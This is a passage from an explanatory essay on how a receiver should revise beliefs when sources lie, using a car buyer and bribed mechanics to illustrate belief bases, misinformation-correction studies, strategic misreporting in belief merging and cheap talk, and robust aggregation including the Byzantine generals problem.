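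De Kleer's system can also keep working with inconsistent information. If the seller says, as report 5, that the gearbox is sound, the sets {3, 5} and {1, 2, 5} are contradictory. The system records this and continues to use every claim that doesn't depend on either combination. De Kleer came to the idea partly through a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits. Its assumptions were that each component was working, so when a prediction clashed with a measurement, one of the components behind the prediction had failed. Sources can take the place of components. If the buyer opens the gearbox and finds it sound, she knows that B's report is false and that at least one of A's and her friend's is too. Her best next check is whichever one tells her most about those two.

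The labels can become very long. If an argument has ten steps and either of two reports would support each step, its conclusion has 1,024 minimal sets. Labels also can't represent degrees of belief. When A is exposed, the system keeps the belief in a fault, whereas its probability would drop from 0.69 to 0.43. And the system will not lower the buyer's trust in B unless she recorded that it came partly from his agreement with A.

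### Recomputing the probabilities

A receiver who uses probabilities can do the equivalent by going back to her original prior and updating again on every report except the liar's. In the example, she would start at 0.2 and update on B's report alone. If she has kept a full table of the possibilities, she can use a quicker method.

| Gearbox | Who is reliable | Before the reports | After both say "faulty" | After she learns that A is unreliable |
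|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Both | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Faulty | A only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Faulty | B only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Faulty | Neither | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Sound | Neither | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Sound | At least one | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

She removes the rows in which A is reliable and rescales the rest. The faulty rows then add up to 0.43, and the one row in which B is reliable has probability 0.29. Strictly speaking, she has withdrawn nothing, because her evidence was that A said "faulty", and he did say it. She has now learned more about why he said it.

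This works only for discoveries that the table allows for. The table has no row in which B copied A, or in which a reliable mechanic looked at the wrong car. She can't add such a possibility by rescaling, because the reports have already given zero probability to some of the rows she would need. She has to go back to the prior and the list of reports.

A full table also becomes enormous. Ten mechanics and thirty cars give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, while the list of reports would have at most 300 entries if each mechanic reported once on each car. To recompute from the list, she can go through the 1,024 possible sets of reliable mechanics and, within each, deal with the cars one at a time. With fifty mechanics there would be too many sets to go through, and she would have to approximate. A receiver who keeps only running totals avoids the large table and the recomputation, but she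 can't undo a lie when she discovers one.

### Hard cases

The buyer can see from the record which of her beliefs rested on A's word, but not how many of them to give up, since liars say many true things. Suppose A also told her that the front tyres are worn and the brake fluid is old. She looked at the tyres herself, so she has separate support for that belief and should keep it. She hasn't checked the brake fluid. If she drops everything he told her, she may lose some truths, but if she keeps whatever sounds harmless, she keeps what a clever liar would add to seem honest. The sensible test is whether his motive for lying extends to the claim. A dealer who wants to put her off gains from any defect, so she should doubt the claim about the brake fluid. If A said that the suspension was in good order, he was speaking against the interests of the dealer who paid him, and she can go on believing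 it. His correct diagnoses of other cars are still good evidence that he knows his job.

She may also have to restore beliefs. If A told her that a competitor writes his own reviews, she may have rejected the competitor's finding that the gearbox is sound. Once she withdraws A's claim, she should count that finding again, which she can do only if she kept a record of the competitor's report when she rejected it.

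What should she make of a known liar's claims about the gearbox itself? She should ignore a man who reports a fault whatever he finds and reverse one who inverts the truth, but usually she can't be sure which he is. Let *s* be her probability that he is honest about this car, *b* that he would say "faulty" regardless, and *q* that he says the opposite of what he knows. The likelihood ratio of his report is then

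(*s* + *b*) / (*b* + *q*)

This is below 1 only if *q* is greater than *s*, so she should reverse his claim only if she thinks he is more likely to be inverting the truth than to be honest this time. Even then the effect may be small. With *s* at 0.1, *b* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.3, his report lowers her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.16. Merdes and colleagues argue that if systematic liars are rare, a receiver who rules them out may end up with more accurate beliefs, because she never mistakes an honest source for a systematic liar.

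The most awkward beliefs to repair are those that determined what the buyer checked next. Believing in a gearbox fault, she paid a specialist to open the gearbox and never had the clutch examined. The specialist's findings still count in full, because their likelihood ratio depends on the gearbox and not on why she asked. But she still lacks evidence about the clutch, and it would be a mistake to treat the absence of reported problems as a sign that it is sound.

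The problem is worse if the liar, A, chose what she saw. Suppose that each of ten parts has a 10% chance of being worn in a well-kept car and a 30% chance in a neglected one. If she picks a part at random and finds it worn, the likelihood ratio in favour of neglect is 3. If A instead knew the state of all ten parts and pointed her to a worn one whenever there was one, she would see a worn part in 65% of well-kept cars and 97% of neglected ones, so the ratio would be only about 1.5. A label that listed only her eyesight as the basis for her belief would leave the belief untouched, even though its strength also depended on how A chose the part.

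### The continued influence effect

People often keep using information after being told it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow ran the first experiments on it, and Johnson and Seifert followed in 1994. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes the usual design. Participants read a news report about an event, such as a waterworks shutting down because there are dead fish in the river. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then retracts the accusation, explaining that there is no evidence against the company. Participants typically still agree with the accusation and with inferences from it, such as that the company should take responsibility.

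Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them!*, tested something close to the buyer's situation, in which people learn that the source had a motive. Participants read short invented articles, each containing a false claim, such as a researcher's statement that a blood-pressure drug also relieved menopause symptoms. Depending on the condition, the article then corrected the claim, revealed that the researcher had taken undisclosed money from the drug's maker, did both, or did neither. Participants then rated statements that depended on the claim, such as whether health insurance should cover the drug, on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean heavier reliance on the false claim. The first experiment had 292 participants, and the second, which also compared people with media outlets as sources, had 564.

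| What participants read | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, person as source | Experiment 2, media outlet as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Claim, then the source's conflict of interest | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.18 |
| Claim, then the source's record of false claims | – | 4.71 | 5.30 |
| Claim, then a correction | 4.62 | – | – |
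| Claim, then a correction and the conflict of interest | 4.17 | – | – |

Exposing the conflict of interest removed about 60% of the claim's effect. A correction removed about 80%, and the two together brought participants back to the level of those who had never read the claim. In the second experiment, participants also became less willing to believe new claims from an exposed source. For a person with a conflict of interest, belief in new claims fell from 5.86 to 4.60.

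The remainder is not clearly a mistake. A researcher with an undisclosed sponsor may still be right about the drug, so a reader could reasonably stay a little above the baseline. The buyer's case differs because she knows the dealer paid A to say one particular thing. The 20% that survived an outright correction is harder to excuse, although a reader who doubted the person making the correction might defend it.

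When people learn about a source's credibility may matter a great deal. Hey and colleagues gave 435 participants the waterworks report and varied whether the accusation and the retraction came from a professional journalist or from a blogger with a history of misleading posts. Among participants who learned this just before reading each statement, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence effect and a credible retractor weakened it by about as much (partial η² of 0.14 and 0.12, where 0.14 is conventionally large). Other participants learned it only after they had read the statement and answered questions about what had happened. The credibility of either speaker made no detectable difference to how this group judged the accusation 45 minutes later, even though they rated the bloggers as less credible when asked. Before they knew anything about the accuser, they had believed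 him about as much as the first group believed the journalist.

This seems to conflict with Ecker and colleagues, whose participants also learned about the source after reading the claim. But those participants learned immediately, through an accusation against the source about that specific claim and an instruction to disregard it, and they answered about a minute after they finished reading. Hey and colleagues had their participants think through the speaker's accusation before learning about the speaker. By then, participants had probably built the accusation into their picture of the event, and a general remark about the speaker did not lead them to change it. Sources are usually exposed late in everyday life too. The buyer may hear about the payment weeks after she has planned around the fault.

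Two other findings bear on how to word an exposure. According to Ecker and colleagues, Barnes and others found that attacking a scientist's honesty reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly, whereas attacking the scientist's competence had no effect. But when a correction is given, adding that the falsehood was deliberate may not help. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) found that a correction worked no better when it explained the falsehood as a lie or an honest error than when it gave no explanation (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*).

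### How large is the effect?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, agree that misinformation keeps some influence after it is corrected, but disagree about how much. *Debunking*, which covered 52 samples and 6,878 people, found that misinformation persisted after correction by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, a large effect. Corrections had effects of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05, which is equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation and barely significant.

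More recent work disagrees about how well corrections work. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies of misinformation about science and found that corrections had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to*, maintain that attempts to debunk such claims fail on average, and explain that they combined several kinds of study, including studies of belief updating, belief perseverance and continued influence. Combining them is a reason to doubt that the average describes any one kind. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues more generally that such averages mix sound studies with badly designed ones and should not be taken at face value. Single experiments with a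 clear baseline, such as those by Ecker and colleagues, are a better guide to the effect of one exposure.

The effect may also depend on what people inferred before the correction. *Debunking* found more persistence when people had thought of their own reasons for the false claim. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose that readers draw spontaneous conclusions from a false claim, for example about what sort of person its subject is, and that these conclusions explain why its effect persists. A buyer who hears that the seller hid a fault may conclude that he is a crook, and may still think so after she learns that there was no fault. A belief base prevents this mistake by tying each conclusion to the report behind it.

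However, the evidence on impressions of people is mixed. In three experiments reported in *Did he or didn't he?*, one damaging falsehood strongly affected participants' opinions of a person. After a retraction, one experiment found a small remaining effect and the other two found none.

The most consistent remedy for the continued influence of a retracted claim is to offer another explanation of the event. Johnson and Seifert, and several groups since, found that this reduced the influence but often did not eliminate it. Participants may be reluctant to drop a cause if that leaves the event unexplained. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world, and come from the source of the falsehood. So the buyer will find it easier to stop believing in a gearbox fault if A admits the lie himself and someone tells her the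 grinding noise came from a loose heat shield.

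## Can a source gain by lying to a receiver whose method it knows?

So far, the mechanic's habits have been fixed. He reports a fault in a fixed percentage of sound gearboxes, or says whatever a dealer pays him to say, without considering how the buyer will use what he says. A cleverer mechanic would take her method into account. If he knows that she combines several opinions, he can slant his own to move the result in his favor, and if he knows that she trusts people with good records, he can earn a good record.

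### Marie's holiday

Belief merging combines the beliefs of several sources into one consistent set. Each source submits the states it considers possible, and a merging operator picks the states closest to all the submissions. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between two states, for instance by counting the facts on which they differ.
2. Measure the distance from a state to a source by finding the nearest state the source submitted.
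3. Combine the distances to all the sources, by adding them up or by taking the largest, and keep the states with the lowest result.

In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007) study when a source can gain by misreporting its beliefs or goals. Their operators can merge either, and their running example merges goals. Three friends are planning a holiday, which can be long or short and can include the seaside, the mountains, both or neither. Marie would accept a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, or a long one with both seaside and mountains. Alain would accept a short mountain holiday or a long seaside one, and Pierre a short holiday at home or a long seaside one.

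In the table, the three digits stand for long, seaside and mountains, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Holiday | Marie | Alain | Pierre | Total | Marie, if she lies | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
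| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, the result is {000, 001, 110}, so the friends may end up with 110, a long seaside holiday that Marie doesn't want. If she leaves 111 out of her stated goals, the result is {000, 001}, and she is happy with both. The lie works because 111 differs from 110 in only one respect, so her honest answer gave partial support to 110.

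A merging operator is strategy-proof if no source can get a result it prefers by misreporting. This one is not.

### What counts as a gain?

Marie has said which holidays she accepts but not how she feels about a result that mixes good and bad ones, so Everaere and colleagues use three measures of satisfaction. A source is satisfied on the weak measure if it accepts at least one state in the result, and on the strong measure if it accepts all of them. The third measure is the share of states in the result that the source accepts. Marie's lie doesn't change her score on the weak measure, since she was already satisfied, but it raises her score from 0 to 1 on the strong measure and from 2/3 to 1 on the third.

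| Merging operator | Weak measure | Strong measure | Share of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two different states count as equally far apart | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof |
| Count differing facts, add up the distances | Only if the source accepts a single state, or there are two sources and no constraints | The same | Only if the source accepts a single state |
| Count differing facts, compare the largest distances first, then the next largest | No | Only with two sources, a single accepted state and no constraints | No |
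| Pool all the sources' sentences and keep what follows from every consistent selection that cannot grow | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | No |

A constraint here is a condition that the result must meet, such as a physical law.

The first row is the safest because it ignores near misses. When the distances are added up, it is the same as approval voting, in which each person approves as many options as she likes and the options with the most approvals win. If the three friends report honestly, the result is the same as before, with two approvals each for 000, 001 and 110. Marie can no longer improve it by dropping 111, since approving 111 takes no votes from 110. The drawback is that two mechanics who disagree about one small detail of a car count as just as far apart as two who disagree about everything.

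A source that accepts only one state, *s*, cannot gain by lying to a receiver that adds up distances. If the source reports a different state, *t*, the total for *s* rises by the distance between *s* and *t*. No other state's total can rise by more than that, because the distance from any state to *t* is at most its distance to *s* plus the distance from *s* to *t*. So if *s* wins after the lie, it would also have won after an honest report. Marie can gain only because she accepts several states and benefits from hiding one.

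The operator in the third row looks for a compromise close to every source, and it is the easiest to exploit. Everaere and colleagues explain that a small change in one submission can shift such a compromise a long way, while an operator that follows the majority often ignores outlying views. A source dealing with a compromiser can therefore submit a more extreme view than it holds, much as a haggler offers less than he expects to pay.

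Under the operators in the first three rows, a source never gains by claiming to accept more states than it does. A successful lie must claim more certainty than the source has, or claim something else entirely. With the additive operator, Marie could go further and say that she will only stay at home, which would make the result 000 alone.

The guarantees also depend on the measures. If a source still cares how close the result comes when it can't get any state it accepts, Everaere and colleagues show that none of the main operators is strategy-proof, even with two sources that each accept a single state. Suppose mechanic A believes that a car's gearbox and clutch are both sound, and mechanic B believes that both are faulty. The buyer knows that at least one is faulty, and she uses the operator in the first row. A's honest report names a state she has ruled out, so it has no effect and she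 believes B. If A says instead that only the clutch is faulty, she is left undecided between the two reports. That result is nearer to what A believes, so he gains by lying.

All these measures assume that a source wants the group to share its real beliefs, but a bribed mechanic wants the buyer to believe something he thinks is false. Strategy-proofness gives her little protection from him. It guarantees that a source who believes there is a fault can do no better than report it. The bribed mechanic wants the same result as that source, so he too can do no better than report a fault. With a strategy-proof operator, the buyer doesn't have to guess at elaborate misreports, but she learns only what each source wants her to believe.

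### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting has a problem of this kind. Suppose voters rank at least three options, a rule picks one winner from any set of rankings, and every option can win. Then either some voter can sometimes gain by lying about her ranking, or one voter is a dictator whose top choice always wins.

The theorem does not apply to the operators in the first row of the table, because each source only divides the states into acceptable and unacceptable, and the result may contain several states. Both features matter, but neither is enough in general to avoid such a result. Voting theorists have proved similar theorems for rules that return sets of winners, when each voter judges a set by the probability she assigns to each option in it.

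Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, avoid this problem by asking sources for more information. Each source gives every state a number, from 0 for the most plausible to an agreed maximum, such as 5, for the least. The receiver gives each state the highest number that any source gave it, and believes whatever is true in every state with the lowest number. Chopra and colleagues measure a source's satisfaction by how close the final numbers are to its own.

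On this measure the rule is strategy-proof, because the final number for a state is never below the source's own. If the final number is higher, somebody else set it and the source cannot bring it down. If the two are equal, the source already has what it wants. Staying silent doesn't help either. Groups of sources cannot gain by lying together, provided a result counts as closer only when it is no further off on any state.

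Whether this protects the buyer depends on whether mechanics care about the numbers or about what she ends up believing. Suppose they give the following:

| | Mechanic A | Mechanic B | Highest | Highest, if A exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound gearbox | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty gearbox | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The buyer concludes that the gearbox is faulty, because 2 is lower than 3. If A raises the number he reports for a faulty gearbox to 5, she concludes that it is sound, which is what he believes. By Chopra and colleagues' measure he has lost, because the final number for a faulty gearbox is now three steps from the number he actually holds instead of equal to it. They discuss a similar case and defend their measure by arguing that each state's number should be judged separately. That loss will not matter to a mechanic who cares about the buyer's decision.

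The rule also lets any source veto any state. If a bribed mechanic gives "sound" a 5, its score stays at 5 however many honest mechanics give it a 0. And the rule assumes that a given score means the same from every source. Everaere and colleagues point out that social choice theorists consider this a very strong assumption about human preferences.

### Overstating to a trusting receiver

A receiver who hears only one source can also invite lies, even if she uses trust-sensitive revision, which widens each report to allow for the limits of the source's expertise. Booth and Hunter define a method as non-manipulable if, whenever a source cannot make the receiver believe *p* by saying *p*, no other consistent report would make her believe it. They prove that trust-sensitive revision fails this test:

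1. Suppose the receiver doesn't already reject *p*, and would believe the source if he said "not *p*". Her widened version of "not *p*" must then leave out at least one cell of her trust partition. Every state in that cell is one in which *p* is true, so he can make her believe *p* by reporting that cell.
2. If the method were non-manipulable, he could also make her believe *p* by simply saying *p*.
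3. So any receiver who would believe "not *p*" from him, and had not already rejected *p*, would believe *p* from him as well.
4. The lamp with two batteries is a counterexample.

In that example, the rival tests the lamp in private. The man believes him if he says that the rival's battery is dead or that both batteries work, but not if he says only that the rival's battery works. So a rival who saw a dim light and wants credit for his battery should say it was bright.

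Booth and Hunter also show that if the plain report fails, a vaguer one fails too. This matches the result for merging, where a source never gains by pretending to accept more states.

They regard this weakness as neither surprising nor undesirable, because someone who trusts a source to draw certain distinctions has to accept the consequences. That is fair if the source is honest, but the man with the battery can work out his rival's incentive as easily as the rival can. If he expects to hear "both batteries work" whenever the lamp lights, he learns only that the lamp lit from hearing it.

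### When the buyer expects exaggeration

Economists use a model called cheap talk, described in Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007), to study receivers who reason in this way. A sender learns a fact that the receiver doesn't know and sends any message, after which the receiver acts. Their payoffs depend on the fact and the action, but not on the message itself. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

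If the sender's and receiver's interests coincide, the sender can tell the truth, but if they are too far apart, the receiver learns nothing from what he says. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants, all of whom will say they are good, how good they are. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cases where the two sides' interests partly align.

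Suppose a mechanic knows how worn a gearbox is, on a scale from 0 (new) to 1 (useless), and every value is equally likely. The buyer decides how much money to set aside for repairs, on the same scale, and wants the sum to match the wear. The mechanic will do the repairs, so he wants the sum to exceed the wear by 1/20. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the sum she sets aside and their own preferred sum.

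A source who wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.05 above the truth can't give an exact figure and be believed. If she believed him, he would add 0.05 to the true figure. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, he would add 0.10, and so on without end. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that in equilibrium the source divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

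The cut-offs between the intervals follow from two conditions. When the buyer learns the interval, her best choice is its midpoint. And when the wear is exactly at a cut-off, the mechanic must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or he would move the cut-off. So the sum he wants there, the cut-off plus 0.05, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Written out for three successive boundaries *x*, *y* and *z*, this is

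*y* + 0.05 = ½ [ (*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2 ]

which simplifies to

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 0.2

Each interval is therefore 0.2 longer than the one below it. With three intervals, the lengths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which gives cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. So at most three messages can carry information.

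| Messages | Cut-offs | Sums she sets aside | Her average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |

With a bias of 0.01 there could be seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more no message would carry any information. All three rows are equilibria, including the one in which the receiver ignores the source and the source says whatever he likes, and the model doesn't determine which one they will reach.

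The mechanic's message is most precise when he reports little wear, because he would like her to set aside more money. If he says the gearbox is nearly new, she can estimate its condition to within 0.13, but "badly worn" covers more than half the scale. The Bovens–Hartmann model likewise gave more weight to a source who speaks against his interest.

The mechanic can say something false without misleading her. If the wear is 0.5 and he says it is 0.9, she takes him to mean only "badly worn" and sets aside 0.73, as she would for any gearbox in that interval. Eilat and Neeman (2023) argue that deception should be judged against what the receiver expects in equilibrium, since someone who doesn't believe a statement cannot be deceived by it. On this view a lie need not deceive her, but she is still harmed because she learns less than he knows.

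He loses too. His average loss in any of these equilibria is hers plus 0.0025, or about 0.018 with three messages. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, his loss would be only 0.0025. He can't, because once he has seen the gearbox he would rather exaggerate.

### Honest until it pays

In the cheap talk model, the buyer knows the mechanic's bias. More often she is unsure whether he has one, and then it seems natural to judge him by his past conduct. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour makes a person credible, which gives him a reason to build a reputation and, in some situations, to exploit it later. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until he would gain more from a lie than from keeping his reputation.

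Suppose the buyer trades in used cars and sends them one after another to a dishonest mechanic. He earns £50 for each examination. He can also take a bribe to give a false report. The bribe is usually £100, but for one car in ten it is £2,000. If he gives a false report, she always finds out and never uses him again. He values income from the next car at 90% of the same income from this one.

If he turns down the small bribes and takes the first large one, his prospects at the start of any job, *W*, satisfy

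*W* = 50 + 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *W*

so *W* is about £1,316. After a truthful report, his future with her is worth 0.9 × *W*, or about £1,184. He should therefore refuse £100 and accept £2,000.

Suppose the source is first offered a large bribe on the tenth car. A buyer who starts from Beta(2,1) and checks every outcome, as in Olsson's model, has by then seen nine correct reports, which have raised her mean trust from 0.67 to 0.92. His lie raises her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.73. The same lie on the first day would have raised it only to 0.33. She measured his reliability correctly up to that point, but he chose when to start lying.

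The record misleads her because she asked only how often he was right. On the nine cars with small bribes, honest and dishonest mechanics would both have told the truth, so his correct reports are evidence of competence but not of honesty (the likelihood ratio is 1). If one mechanic in ten is dishonest, and she knows that none of the nine cars carried a large bribe, the chance that he is dishonest is still one in ten. If she can't tell which cars carried a large bribe, nine correct reports reduce that chance to about 4%, because a dishonest mechanic would have had a 39% chance of not yet meeting one. One truthful report on a car with a £2,000 bribe would clear him completely. The more a liar would have had to give up to earn a track record, the more weight it should therefore carry. This puts the buyer at a disadvantage, because the mechanic knows what he turned down and she can only guess.

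Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage sources of secret intelligence, note that in models of this sort trust-building typically comes before exploitation. The pattern also depends on the prospect of future dealings. A mechanic can expect no more business from the private buyer who wants one car, so concern for his reputation restrains the mechanic only if other customers will hear what he did.

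Rules that adjust trust in a source based on its reports also affect honest sources. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, a report of a fault lowered the buyer's trust in the mechanic from 0.5 to 0.29, whereas a report of no fault would have raised it to 0.62. An honest mechanic who wants the buyer to believe him next time has a reason to keep quiet about an unexpected fault. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, model experts who want to appear well informed and whose clients judge them on their advice and what happened. Even when the experts can say anything, at most two messages carry information. They can credibly convey which way their evidence points but not how strongly, and clients learn about their ability only slowly.

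### Penalties, evidence and limits on reports

The buyer could deter the mechanic from lying by penalising false reports. If a bribe is worth £2,000 and she checks a quarter of his reports, the penalty has to exceed £8,000. But she often can't tell a lie from a mistake, so an honest mechanic who is 95% sure of a fault would face an expected penalty of £100 for reporting it. That is twice his fee, so he might prefer to say nothing.

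The customer also has to keep checking. If the penalty stopped all lying, she would save money by no longer checking, and lying would become profitable again. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, studies a relationship in which the receiver can detect a lie only by inspecting. In one stable outcome, she inspects according to a cut-off. Punishing a detected lie for a limited time produces the same cut-offs as ending the relationship, so she can keep a mechanic in check without dismissing him for ever. An honest mechanic can also volunteer for a penalty by guaranteeing his diagnosis. The guarantee costs him less than it would cost a liar, so offering it is some evidence of honesty.

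Some sources will avoid lying without the threat of a fine. Eilat and Neeman cite an extensive experimental literature documenting that people dislike lying even when it isn't punished. But the buyer can't count on this with a stranger who has taken £2,000.

A source that can't fake evidence can still withhold it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such sources to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose every seller has an official certificate that grades his car. A buyer who sees no certificate assumes the car is average, so the sellers of the best cars show theirs. The cars without a visible certificate are now worse on average, so the sellers of the next best cars show theirs too, and eventually only the sellers of the worst cars have any reason to hide their grades. This breaks down if some honest sellers never had a certificate, because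 sellers who hide theirs can then pass for them. A source can also choose which genuine evidence to show, as mechanic A did when showing the buyer the worn part.

A receiver who hides her method can make lying riskier. Everaere and colleagues assume that a source knows both the operator and everyone else's submission, and without that knowledge a lie can backfire. If Alain had accepted only 111 and Pierre only 110, Marie's honest submission would have produced 111, which she likes, while leaving it out would have produced a tie between 111 and 110. But secrecy doesn't stop a source whose best lie is the same under almost any method, such as a mechanic who wants the buyer to believe there is a fault. Methods are also hard to hide for long, since an observer can recover a trust partition from a receiver's responses. And an honest source who doesn't know how the receiver weighs evidence can't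 tell which evidence she needs. Everaere and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of computing a successful lie might offer some protection, although they think manipulation is a more serious threat from artificial agents than from people, because artificial agents can compute more.

The receiver can instead restrict what a source may say. Adding up distances is strategy-proof when each source accepts a single state, so an organiser might require everyone to name exactly one. But Marie accepts three, so she would have to choose. If she named 111, the result would be 110, and if she named 000, it would be 000. Both answers are true but incomplete, so she still has to work out which one to give, and the group never learns about her other options. Restricting the mechanic to "worn" or "not worn" makes the buyer worse off, because her error in the best equilibrium with two messages is 0.023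 instead of 0.016.

She would do better to promise in advance to set aside whatever sum he names. He would then name a figure 0.05 too high every time, and her average squared error would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is when she interprets his words with his bias in mind. The promise has to bind her, because once she hears his figure she will want to subtract 0.05, and if he expects her to, he will go back to exaggerating. The promise also helps her only if his bias is small. If he wanted her to set aside 0.3 too much, her average squared error would be 0.09, and she would do slightly better to ignore him and set aside half.

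## How many dishonest sources can a group estimate withstand?

A buyer who can ask only one mechanic has to work out what he stands to gain. If she can ask several, and enough of them are honest, she may be able to combine their answers so that the dishonest ones have little effect.

Suppose she asks seven mechanics what the gearbox repair will cost. Their estimates, in hundreds of pounds, are 10, 11, 10, 12, 11, 100 and 100. A rival dealer has paid the last two mechanics. The mean is 36.3, about three times the highest honest estimate. The median, which is the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 11. She could also use a trimmed mean, which drops the extremes before averaging. If she drops the two highest and the two lowest, the other three average 11.3.

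The liars can still move the median a little. If both had said 0 instead of 100, the median would have been 10. But as long as fewer than half the reports are dishonest, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports, whatever the liars say.

### Breakdown points

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define a rule's breakdown point for a given set of reports as the smallest share of the reports that someone must change to push the result as far away as they like. The table shows what happens if the dealer also pays the fifth mechanic, and then the fourth, to say 100.

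| Rule | Two say 100 | Three say 100 | Four say 100 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.3 | 49.0 | 61.6 | 1/7 |
| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 11.3 | 41.0 | 70.3 | 3/7 |
| Median | 11 | 12 | 100 | 4/7 |

Davies and Gather prove that no rule can have a higher breakdown point than the median if it treats all parts of the scale alike, meaning that adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the result. The reason is easiest to see with six reports, three of them dishonest:

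1. Suppose six honest reports give the result *R*, and the rule can withstand three liars. If three mechanics add a huge amount *L* to their figures, the result must stay within some fixed distance of *R*.
2. Now suppose that the repair really costs *L* more. Six honest reports would then give *R* + *L*. If the other three mechanics subtract *L* from their figures, the result must stay within the same fixed distance of *R* + *L*.
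3. The buyer sees the same six numbers in both cases, three low and three high, so the rule gives her the same result.
4. If *L* is large enough, no result can be close to both *R* and *R* + *L*.

If the buyer knows from outside the group that a new gearbox costs 20, she can treat every higher estimate as 20, and no number of liars can push the result above that. Davies and Gather would give this rule a breakdown point of 1, but four liars can still raise her median to 20, nearly twice the true cost. The breakdown point measures the share of liars needed to ruin an estimate completely, but not how far a smaller share can shift it.

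Asking more mechanics doesn't remove this smaller shift. Suppose honest estimates follow a bell curve around the true cost, and every liar names a very high figure. If 10% of the sources are liars, the median is too high by 0.14 standard deviations. At 20% it is too high by 0.32, and at 40% by 0.97. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that no other method can eliminate the error either, because liars can make two slightly different true costs produce the same mixture of reports.

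### When receivers must agree with each other

The median protects a buyer who hears all seven mechanics herself. Two business partners who each phone the mechanics have a further problem, because a mechanic can tell one partner that the gearbox is faulty and the other that it is sound. A source that may say anything, including different things to different receivers, is a Byzantine source. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which is about making computer systems work even when some components fail and send conflicting information to the others.

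In their story, several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. If every loyal general had the same list of opinions, they could all take the majority view and act together. But a traitor can send different opinions to different generals, so they first need a way to agree on what each general said. Lamport and colleagues therefore consider one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, and they set two conditions:

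- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order he sent.

If the messages are unsigned, a lieutenant can lie about what the commander told him. Under these conditions, no method works unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. A single traitor can therefore defeat two loyal generals, even though they are in the majority:

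1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He told me to retreat." By the second condition, the first lieutenant must attack.
2. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully passes on what he heard.
3. The first lieutenant has received exactly the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both.
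4. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever the first one says.
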